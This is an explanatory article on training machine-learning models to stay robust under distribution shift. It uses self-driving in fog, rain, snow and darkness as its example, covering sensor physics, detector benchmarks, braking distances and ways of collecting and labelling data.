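# Training on diverse data and perturbations for robustness, with self-driving in bad weather as the example

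## What diverse training is meant to fix

Training on diverse data is meant to keep machine-learning models working when conditions change. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. When all the examples come from a narrow range of conditions, the model often works well in those conditions but badly in others. Engineers can widen the range by collecting examples from more conditions, altering the examples they already have, or generating artificial ones. Self-driving in bad weather is a useful case to study because companies train mostly on recordings from dry days, and snow, fog, rain and glare change what a car's sensors record and sometimes how the car should drive.

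### From sensor data to motion

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the traditional self-driving system as a chain of five modules. Sensing records the surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). Perception identifies objects, lanes and drivable space in those recordings. Prediction estimates where other road users will move over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace one module without changing the rest, but an early mistake can carry through to later modules, so a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path and perhaps a collision. Information is also lost between modules. Perception typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object, and a planner that receives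 nothing else gets the same input on dry asphalt as on ice.

End-to-end learning replaces the chain with a network, or several connected ones, that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, despite the name, many current systems still compute intermediate pictures of the scene, and that they are end-to-end because the final driving task shapes every part during training. Tesla switched in 2024, when version 12 of its driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a neural network. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats that release as a turning point for the industry.

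A vice president of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems fall short of the company's safety bar. Waymo still trains a model end to end, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks each path it proposes. Both this design and a pure end-to-end system learn from examples, so both are limited by the examples used to train them.

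### Training as average loss

For each training example, a loss function gives a number for how far the model's output lies from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of those numbers over the sample:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an input such as a camera frame, yᵢ is the correct answer for it, L is the loss and n is the number of examples. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Engineers want a low true risk, which is the expected loss over everything the source of the data could produce. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that for the empirical risk to stand in for the true risk, the training sample and the data in use must come from the same distribution. The empirical risk then approaches the true risk as n grows. Opinion polls rely on the same condition, so a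 national poll fails if the pollster calls only one city.

Write P for the distribution behind the training data and Q for the one the model meets in use. The expected loss in use splits into three parts:

R_Q(f) = R̂(f) + [R_P(f) − R̂(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

Training lowers the first part. The second shrinks as the sample grows, and classical learning theory bounds it. The third is the extra error caused by the change in conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this term lies outside ordinary generalisation theory. Another million clear-weather frames may make the second part negligible without reducing the third.

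### How an average hides snow

Rare conditions can fare badly even when the training data do include them. Suppose that 98% of the frames show clear weather and the model gets 2% of those wrong, while the remaining 2% show snow and it gets 40% of those wrong. The average error is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40% = 2.76%, which looks respectable. Two improvements are on offer:

| | Error on clear frames | Error on snowy frames | Average error |
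|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 40% | 2.76% |
| Remove every snow error | 2% | 0% | 1.96% |
| Halve the clear errors | 1% | 40% | 1.78% |

Making the car perfect in snow would raise its average performance by 0.80 percentage points. Halving its clear-weather errors would raise the average by 0.98 points, so anyone who looks only at the average will choose the second improvement, even though it leaves the car exactly as bad in snow.

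A network can still learn to handle snow, since snowy frames produce 29% of all the errors here. With spare capacity, it can lower both error rates, but lowering one competes with lowering the other when capacity, training time or engineers' attention runs short. Once snow makes up more than about 2.4% of frames, removing the snow errors becomes the larger gain.

Real driving datasets are also unbalanced. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a simulator for driving scenes, reports that 93.7% of its training material from fleet recordings was dry, even after the developers had thinned out the common cases. Rain, fog and snow together made up about 6.3%. The developers then discarded about 2% of the clips because a dirty lens or heavy precipitation had spoiled the picture. This was reasonable for image quality, but it also removed some of the worst weather.

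The average error on one mix of conditions is a poor guide to the average error on another. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows that, for two groups, the change in average error equals the change in the minority's share times the gap between the two error rates. If snow goes from 2% of frames to 50%, as it might in a northern January, and the gap is 38 points, the average error rises by 0.48 × 38 = 18.24 points, to 21%, even though the model is unchanged. The paper also reports a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, in which two of four groups supplied 90% of the training examples but all four had equal shares of the test. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, and accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. Worst-case training addresses this problem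 directly by minimising the loss on the hardest group instead of the average loss.

### Scoring a detector

Much of the research on bad weather scores object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), since they have no single error rate like the one in the example. A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The tester picks a confidence cutoff, drops the boxes below it, and matches the rest to the boxes that annotators drew. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a scene holds ten pedestrians and six of the detector's eight boxes are right, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over object classes, usually on a scale from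 0 to 100.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as a match. Many require the predicted and labelled boxes to overlap by a set amount. *nuScenes* (2019), a widely used driving dataset, instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground, and its mAP averages over four limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the nuScenes evaluation leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. If fog or other weather hid an object from both sensors, it would therefore not count as a miss. mAP also pools all the test frames, so a mostly dry test set can hide poor results in snow unless researchers report each kind of weather separately.

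### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but the rule P(y|x), which links each input to its correct answer, stays the same. For example, a parked car looks very different under snow than it does in June, but the right label is still "car". In concept shift, the rule itself changes. The right speed on a straight, empty road may be 80 km/h when the road is dry and 40 km/h when it is covered in packed snow.

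Snow can give a driving model a new kind of input or change the correct output for the same input, depending on what the model receives. An end-to-end network that takes in camera images can, in principle, learn one fixed rule under which a white road means lower speed, so snow is only a new kind of input. A planner that receives only boxes and lane lines gets the same input in snow as in clear weather, but the correct output differs. More training data cannot fix that, so engineers have to add an input, such as an estimate of road grip. Black ice causes the same problem for the end-to-end network when the camera doesn't pick it up.

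A driving model can also cause a shift through its own errors. Many end-to-end systems start by imitating human drivers, who rarely drift towards the kerb. Once the network drifts a little, it sees views that are rare in its training data, makes more errors, and drifts further. Guan and colleagues describe how the developers of ChauffeurNet, a driving model trained by imitation, addressed this by adding synthetic perturbations to the recordings, so that the training data included examples of recovery.

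No method can handle every possible shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is now labeled "dog" and vice versa. Without new labels, nobody could detect the change. Every claim of robustness therefore rests on some assumption about what will stay fixed.

### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it formally as the set of points for which every open region around the point has a probability above zero.

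The concept separates conditions that are scarce in training from conditions that are absent. The standard remedy for scarcity, at least in theory, is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If snow makes up 2% of training and 50% of use, each snowy frame counts 25 times and each clear frame about half. If the training distribution never produces snow, the formula divides by zero. Chen and Xia show that the problem is more basic than the formula, because the training distribution does not determine the correct answers outside its support. The model may well still be right about a snowy frame, since a car under snow keeps much of its outline.

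An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same range of conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. Tamang and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more broadly, for any difference between the training and input distributions, even a change in the proportions of the same conditions. A condition can also be within the range the training data was drawn from but missing from the data itself. If a flooded road appears in one of every 100,000 frames, a random sample of 10,000 frames has about a 90% chance of not including it.

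Experiments often deliberately test models outside the range of their training data. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes from the American dataset BDD100K, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness on ACDC, a Swiss dataset of adverse conditions. The datasets also differ in cameras and streets, so such a test doesn't isolate the effect of weather.

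### Collecting, perturbing, generating

Collecting means recording real drives in more conditions. For the dataset behind *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), a research car with five cameras recorded 25 scenarios, covering four kinds of route in each of fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, plus one run in ordinary light. Real drives also capture side effects of weather, such as spray and dirty lenses, but the team has to wait for the right conditions, and somebody usually has to label the frames.

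Perturbing means altering a real example in a way that usually doesn't change the correct answer. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes how researchers have added computer-generated fog and rain to clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Training on altered copies as well as the originals is called data augmentation. One clear recording can yield versions with many densities of fog, all already labeled. Labels for pedestrians stay correct when fog is added, but the recorded driving speed may not. The human driver was driving in clear weather, so a network that imitates that driver will learn to go at clear-weather speed in fog.

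Generating means producing new sensor data with a simulator or a generative model. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image-editing model to turn clear daytime photographs into bad-weather ones, and combined 2,500 unaltered training images with 625 for each adverse condition. Waymo uses text prompts to change the weather and the time of day in simulated camera and lidar data. Generating overlaps with perturbing, since an edited photograph is partly generated and partly perturbed.

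*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

### Adapting to a condition already at hand

Developers widen the training data before anyone knows which conditions a given car will meet. Adaptation starts later, once data from the new condition is available. Tamang and colleagues sort methods by the data available from the new setting. Transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. A team that trains for weather it has not recorded is doing domain generalisation.

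Training on data from the new setting can improve a detector a great deal. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection...*, took four lidar detectors trained on data from cars and tested them on data from a bicycle in Munich. The detectors scored between 48.4 and 63.5 mAP. After further training on 941 automatically labelled frames from the bicycle, they scored between 71.8 and 77.2, and detection of pedestrians and cyclists improved the most. The test covered only three short scenes from the same bicycle, so it measures how well the detectors adapted to that setting and is little evidence of how they would perform in a third.

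Some methods adapt while the system runs. *CD-Buffer* (2026) adapts a detector trained in clear weather to fog, rain, snow or night using incoming images, without labels or the original training data. It still needs images from the new weather, so when the first ones arrive, the car depends on its earlier training.

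## What bad weather does to sensors, roads and models trained in clear conditions

A car driving in fog for the first time depends on what its sensors can still record and what its model learned earlier. Cameras collect light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, while lidar and radar send out their own signals and time the echoes. Cameras and lidar use light with a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, and automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long. Water drops disturb a signal much more when they are at least as large as its wavelength, so fog that ruins a photograph may hardly affect radar.

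Sensors usually work as designed in bad weather, even when they perform poorly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) treats weather as a performance limit, which is covered by the safety standard ISO 21448. Broken parts, bad calibration and software errors are faults in the strict sense and are covered by ISO 26262. A self-test that checks only for broken hardware may therefore report no problem when a camera points straight at the sun.

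### Cameras

Fog weakens the light travelling from an object to the camera and adds scattered daylight of its own. The standard equation for this is Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, at a rate β that is higher in denser fog. Engineers also use this equation to add simulated fog to clear training images.

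Fog reduces the contrast between neighbouring points on a car, such as a dark tyre and a pale door. It adds the same light, A(1 − t), to both points, so the added light cancels when one is subtracted from the other: I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t. The contrast therefore falls to a fraction t of its clear-air value. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) defines visibility, V, as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Setting t = exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = (ln 20)/β, or about 3/β, so a visibility of 150 m means a β of about 0.02 per metre. A car 50 m away then keeps e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its contrast, and a car 100 m away keeps e⁻², or about 14%.

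Some of this loss is reversible. An ordinary camera stores 256 levels of brightness. If the tyre and the door differ by 100 levels in clear air, they differ by about 14 levels at 100 m in this fog. Software can increase that difference again, though this also amplifies the noise. In fog with 50 m of visibility, they would differ by a quarter of a level at the same distance. The camera rounds that away, leaving very little for software to recover or for a model to learn from.

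Rain and snow can also leave water on the lens. This makes images blurred and out of focus, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), and a drop can cover the same part of the picture for many frames. Snow also hides the cues that distinguish one surface from another. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) trained separate networks for fog, night, rain and snow to label every pixel in a street scene. The scores for road and for pavement were lowest in snow, even though the snow network had trained on snowy images, probably because both surfaces turn white.

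Glare also destroys detail, because each pixel has a maximum reading and all light above that level looks the same. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows examples from driving datasets in which direct sun hid the road surface and lamps left reflections at night. Tunnel exits are especially bad, because the camera goes from darkness to full sun within seconds. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) compared an ordinary colour camera with a short-wave infrared one on a drive through a tunnel. As the car neared the exit, detection dropped sharply with the colour images but stayed fairly stable with the infrared ones.

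Cameras get too little light in the dark. A longer exposure gathers more but blurs anything that moves, and headlights light only part of the scene. Sakaridis's team found that buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky were harder to label at night. Dirt and frost on a sensor cover the same pixels in every frame until removed. Heaters, water-repellent coatings and small wipers help, but Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* that cleaning may wear down the surface over time.

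Human annotators struggle with these images too. Each image in ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours to label. Annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure of, then made a second pass using a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the video around the frame, which let them identify things that the bad-weather image alone didn't show. A network that gets only the bad-weather frame has less information than the annotators had.

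### Lidar

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. The received power therefore falls as

P_received ∝ P_emitted · exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α is the attenuation per metre, which plays the same part as β in the camera equation. Panwar and colleagues use the same coefficient for visibility and for lidar, which allows a direct comparison:

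| Distance | Camera contrast left, 150 m visibility | Lidar power left, 150 m visibility | Camera contrast left, 50 m visibility | Lidar power left, 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 61% | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 37% | 14% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% | 0.25% | under 0.001% |

These losses add to the normal weakening of an echo with distance. Even so, lidar doesn't always fail before a camera does, because it can detect an object from a very weak echo as long as the echo stands out from the background.

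Fog also creates its own echoes. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) models the received power as the sum of the weakened echo from the object and the light that the droplets scatter back. If the object's echo is stronger, the lidar still measures the right distance, but with lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the lidar records a point in mid-air, closer than the object. A distant car can therefore disappear while false points gather near the sensor. Many lidars can record either the strongest echo of each pulse or the last one to arrive. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) found that in real dense fog, the last echoes had less severe noise than the strongest ones but still included a significant number of false points.

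In the FogDrive simulations, a lidar with a nominal range of 120 m returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 m when visibility was 50 m. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a result with no points beyond 20 m at the same visibility. Laser power and the reflectivity of the target could explain the difference, but the simulation may also underestimate how much fog affects lidar.

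Raindrops are larger than fog droplets but far fewer, so rain usually affects lidar less. The same review reports that heavy rain of 45 mm an hour cut the distance at which lidar could recognise a target by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. Even light rain of 2 mm an hour can reduce lidar range from 2 km to 1.2 km, according to the review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, though this matters little to a car lidar that reaches only a few hundred metres. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* explains that a single raindrop right in front of the laser can return a peak like that of a real object on the road.

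Snowflakes add false points to a lidar scan, block real ones and shift others. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) group the effects of bad weather on lidar into two kinds, misplaced points and missing points. They note that most outdoor lidar datasets were collected in normal weather, so a network trained on them has seen few examples of either.

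Darkness doesn't impair lidar, which supplies its own light, but direct sunlight can when the sun is close to the target in the sensor's view. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from a lidar left running outdoors for a long period with the fog, rain, snow and sun measured by weather instruments beside it. The readings included the number of detections from empty air.

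### Radar

Automotive radar works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, at least a hundred times less, so the waves pass through fog with almost no loss. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged. Adding a fog effect would have trained models on signal loss that barely occurs in real fog.

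Many raindrops are a few millimetres across. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports that rain affects radar more than other weather does because the drops are often close to the radar's wavelength in size. They absorb and scatter part of the signal and also send back echoes that clutter the picture. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024), by engineers at Bosch, cites measurements in which both effects made targets harder to detect. Its review of earlier work also found that rain and snow can affect radar significantly, while dust and smoke hardly do.

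Radar works in darkness and glare, but it gives only a coarse picture. When the camera shows only grey, radar can still detect that something large is 80 metres ahead and closing at 15 metres a second. It is much worse at identifying the object, which is partly why car makers combine sensors.

All these figures describe the air between the sensor and the object, but water on the sensor's window or on the object can matter as much. Smith's team, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and its weather service, the Met Office, tested this outdoors between January 2022 and March 2024. They pointed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 m away and surrounded the site with weather instruments. Sensor performance followed rain rate or visibility in several cases, but wet windows and targets obscured the relationship so much that the team could not confidently say at what rain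 rate a given sensor becomes unreliable. Rain gauges add to the problem because they usually measure an average over time at one spot, while the sensor responds to the drops along its whole line of sight and to the water already on its window.

### Slippery roads and shorter sight

Bad weather also changes how the car should drive. A braking car loses its kinetic energy, ½mv², to friction between the tyres and the road. The largest friction force is μmg, where m is the car's mass, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². Over a braking distance d, that force removes μmg·d of energy. Setting the two equal cancels the mass and gives

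d = v²/(2μg)

At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car needs about 23 m to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 82 m on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. A half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 9 m in both cases.

Suppose an obstacle lies 50 m ahead, and the car identifies it perfectly and brakes at once. On dry asphalt it stops with about 27 m to spare. On the snow it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph. To stop on that snow in 23 m, the distance it needs on dry asphalt, the car would have to be travelling at about 21 mph when it braked. Perfect perception would not prevent this crash, because the car was already going too fast when the obstacle came into view.

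Poor visibility makes the problem worse. In an example from Smith's team, heavy rain shortens a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m. A car travelling at 40 mph could not stop within 20 m even on dry asphalt. The software must also account for the shorter range, or it will treat an empty list of objects as an empty road. A detector can do well on every object it can resolve and still give the planner dangerously inaccurate information about what lies ahead.

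Crash statistics are a limited guide to how much slippery roads affect automated cars. Smith and colleagues report that causes other than driver behaviour, a group that includes slippery roads and errors by pedestrians, appear in only 15% of British cases. But most people slow down when they see snow, so the figure is of little use in estimating the risk for a car that doesn't.

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, to reason about such situations. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real camera, lidar and radar recordings, many made in fog, rain, sleet or snow. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the suitably cautious action 92% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did. On questions about which object or area posed the risk, GPT-5 scored 53% and Gemini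 68%.

The high scores for caution are weaker evidence than they look. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, also chose the cautious action in 99.6% of cases, but it correctly answered only 12% of questions about how well a given sensor could observe a given object. A model that always preferred to slow down could probably score about as well on caution without understanding the scene. That habit is also dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for no reason in fog may be hit from behind. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so the exact scores may be out of date.

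### Five detectors trained only in clear weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* measured how much worse a detector performs when its training leaves out bad weather, by training on BDD100K and testing on ACDC. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built BDD100K from 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each. Tens of thousands of drivers had uploaded them, largely from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Annotators drew boxes around the objects in one frame of each video and tagged the weather and the time of day. For ACDC, Sakaridis's team recorded one adverse condition at a time and kept only the stretches where it was intense.

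The researchers trained the models on 12,424 clear daytime images, used 1,757 more to choose between versions of each model, and tested on another 3,563 clear ones. They then tested the models, without further training, on 490 images with fog, 1,661 with rain, 496 with snow and 487 taken at night. The rainy set is larger than the 1,000 rainy images in ACDC's 2021 release, so it must come from a later or differently sorted version.

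They compared five detectors. YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m find and classify objects in a single pass, and the first of these is a small model for limited hardware. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict all the boxes together. The score was mAP50, for which a predicted box must overlap the labelled one by at least 50%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Two formulas then express the damage:

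Drop = max(0, (mAP_clear − mAP_weather)/mAP_clear × 100%)

Weather Robustness Index = (average mAP over the four conditions)/mAP_clear

If a detector scores 60 in clear weather and 45 in rain, its score drops by 25%. An index of 0.75 means a detector keeps three quarters of its clear-weather score on average.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | Robustness Index |
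|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0.00% | 29.38% | 23.53% | 57.51% | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.15% | 24.57% | 23.32% | 52.76% | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0.00% | 24.11% | 24.36% | 53.58% | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0.00% | 19.15% | 16.05% | 50.39% | 0.804 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 2.97% | 35.39% | 24.40% | 62.90% | 0.686 |

Every detector did worst at night, losing more than half its score. Fog barely lowered the scores, which is surprising given how it degrades images.

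Faster R-CNN has the best index, but YOLO11m was the better detector in bad weather, averaging 50.9 over the four conditions against 45.0 for Faster R-CNN. YOLO11m also did better at night. The index measures how little a detector's score falls from its clear-weather level, so a detector can rank well even if it scored lower in clear weather. DETR's last place may be due more to the training set-up than to its design. All five detectors were trained with a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate that DETR's developers used for its transformer, and DETR's score was already very low in clear weather.

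The losses also varied greatly between classes of object. The table gives the range across the five detectors:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Labelled examples at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,000 |
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 829 |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 22 |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 57 |

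The overall score gives each class equal weight, so 22 trucks count as much as 2,000 cars. If YOLO11m's score covered only cars and people, its drop at night would be about 27% instead of 54%. The overall drops in score at night therefore depend heavily on results for 79 large vehicles. The result for people is more reliable and matters more for safety. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while its precision hardly changed. It mostly failed by missing people rather than by raising false alarms.

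The study also measured calibration, meaning how well a detector's confidence matches how often it is right. If 100 boxes each have a confidence of 0.8 and only 60 of them are correct, the gap is 0.2. Expected Calibration Error sorts all the boxes into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of boxes in bin m, N is the total number of boxes, and conf and acc are the average confidence of the boxes in a bin and the share of them that are correct. All three YOLO models had errors below 0.022 in every condition, and each model's error was slightly lower in bad weather than in clear. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

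The YOLO calibration figures do not account for missed pedestrians, because calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. YOLO11m had a lower calibration error at night than by day, even though it missed many more people at night. Many boxes with confidence near zero can also lower the error, because almost all of them are wrong, which matches their scores. A planner that relied on these confidence scores would get no warning about the people the detector had missed.

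### Weather, place and camera

The two datasets also use different streets and cameras, which affects these drops. Sakaridis's team used a GoPro mounted in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. The ACDC images also contain fewer cars, between 4 and 5 each compared with about 11 in the clear test images, so fewer cars are likely to be hidden behind others.

The fog results suggest that the ACDC scenes are easier in some respects. YOLOv8n scored 65.6 on buses in fog and 53.7 in clear weather. Fog itself does not make buses easier to find, but the foggy images contained only 23 of them, and they may well have been closer or less hidden. The table of drops doesn't show any such improvement because the drop formula turns it into a zero. Nobody measured how thick the fog was, either. The near-zero losses in fog are therefore poor evidence that clear-weather detectors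 cope with fog.

Panwar and colleagues avoided these problems by testing on the same simulated scenes with and without fog. They trained YOLOv8m on clear scenes only, where it scored 69.2 on vehicles. The score fell by 19% to 56.1 with 165 m of visibility, by 34% to 45.9 with 100 m, and by 61% to 27.2 with 50 m. In the densest fog, the detector found 25% of the vehicles, down from 62% in clear scenes. The same model had lost 0.15% in ACDC's fog. The simulation used artificial fog and had no pedestrians, but differences in place, traffic or camera could not have caused the drop.

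In a similar test for darkness, Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K and tested it on other images from the same dataset. It scored 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times, including dawn and dusk, a fall of 23%. Faster R-CNN's score fell by 50% between clear BDD100K images and ACDC's night images. The two falls aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in their classes, scoring and times of day. Still, they suggest that part of the larger fall comes from the change of dataset and ACDC's deliberate choice of intense conditions.

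Night does come out worst in other tests. Sakaridis and colleagues took five networks trained on clear daytime images from German cities and used them to label the pixels of ACDC images. All five scored lowest at night. The other conditions fell in a different order than they had for the detectors, and rain was the easiest. A network's score in clear weather also didn't reliably predict its score on ACDC. HRNet scored 80.4 on the German dataset but only 35.3 on ACDC, while RefineNet, an older network, scored 43.7 on ACDC.

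A fall in score can come from missing information or from unfamiliar images, and training can fix only the second. Testing a detector trained in the same conditions helps to separate the two causes. In the densest simulated fog, a second YOLOv8m trained on such images scored 64.7, recovering almost 90% of what the clear-trained one lost, so most of that loss came from unfamiliarity. Training helped much less in the dark. When Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 non-daytime images, it scored 25.3 on such images, only 1.7 points more than one trained on daytime images. Most of the gap between day and night remained, which suggests that the night images were inherently harder.

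## Collecting and weighting real data from many conditions

A detector trained on foggy images did far better in dense simulated fog than one trained only on clear scenes, so the obvious remedy for bad weather is to record more of it. This is difficult because conditions combine. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes each driving environment by five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. If a team records only cars on rural roads on dry summer days, 8 of the other 95 combinations differ from its data in one factor, 24 in two, 34 in three and 29 in four or five. Adding a sixth factor with three levels, such as clear air, thin fog and dense fog, would triple the total to 288.

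Most of these combinations are rare, and a few, such as snow in summer, hardly ever occur. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 8,000 hours of driving from over ten countries. About 5% of it was on snow or ice, 9% was at night and 4% was on rural roads. If these conditions were independent, snowy rural roads at night would make up 0.05 × 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.018% of the data, or about an hour and a half. The true figure may be higher, because snowy places have long winter nights, but it is probably still very small.

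### Finding rare conditions

A company can send cars to places with bad weather, as Waymo has done for snow, but this is slow. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents the KITScenes LongTail dataset, drawn from two years of data collection. It holds 1,000 nine-second scenarios, or 2.5 hours of driving. They include adverse weather, construction zones, road closures, accidents and uncommon manoeuvres such as overtaking. Even in this collection of rare events, 88% of the scenarios took place in daylight.

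Engineers can also search the recordings they already have. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, defined 23 scenario types using the planned route, the road layout, the movements of nearby road users and the car's own motion. These scenario types can be used to find rare manoeuvres but not fog, because none of that information describes the weather. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a vision-language model to caption each clip, then grouped the clips by the words in their captions. One of the six groups was distinguished by words such as "precipitation", "overcast" and "cloudy". That group could easily include both dull days and downpours, so a search for heavy rain would need more specific captions.

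Some useful recordings are already public but little used. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports that Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 made reasoning errors on data from Northern Europe and India. The paper argues that researchers lack good ways to find, combine and learn from such datasets.

### Labelling with foundation models

Recordings also need labels, but people can label only a small part of them. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* started with 1,218,990 frames from a five-camera car. The researchers removed the stretches outside the planned routes and kept two frames a second instead of ten, since frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. That left 156,345 frames. They labelled 750 by hand, 30 from each of 25 scenarios, and set them aside for testing.

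The team labelled the rest with SAM3, a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on very broad data that developers can apply to many tasks. Given a text prompt such as "pedestrian", SAM3 outlines every matching object in an image. The team prompted it with 14 class names, merged the results into eight classes and removed duplicate boxes. SAM3 is too slow to run in a moving car but can label recordings overnight, so the team used its labels to train YOLOv8, the fast detector from the earlier weather tests.

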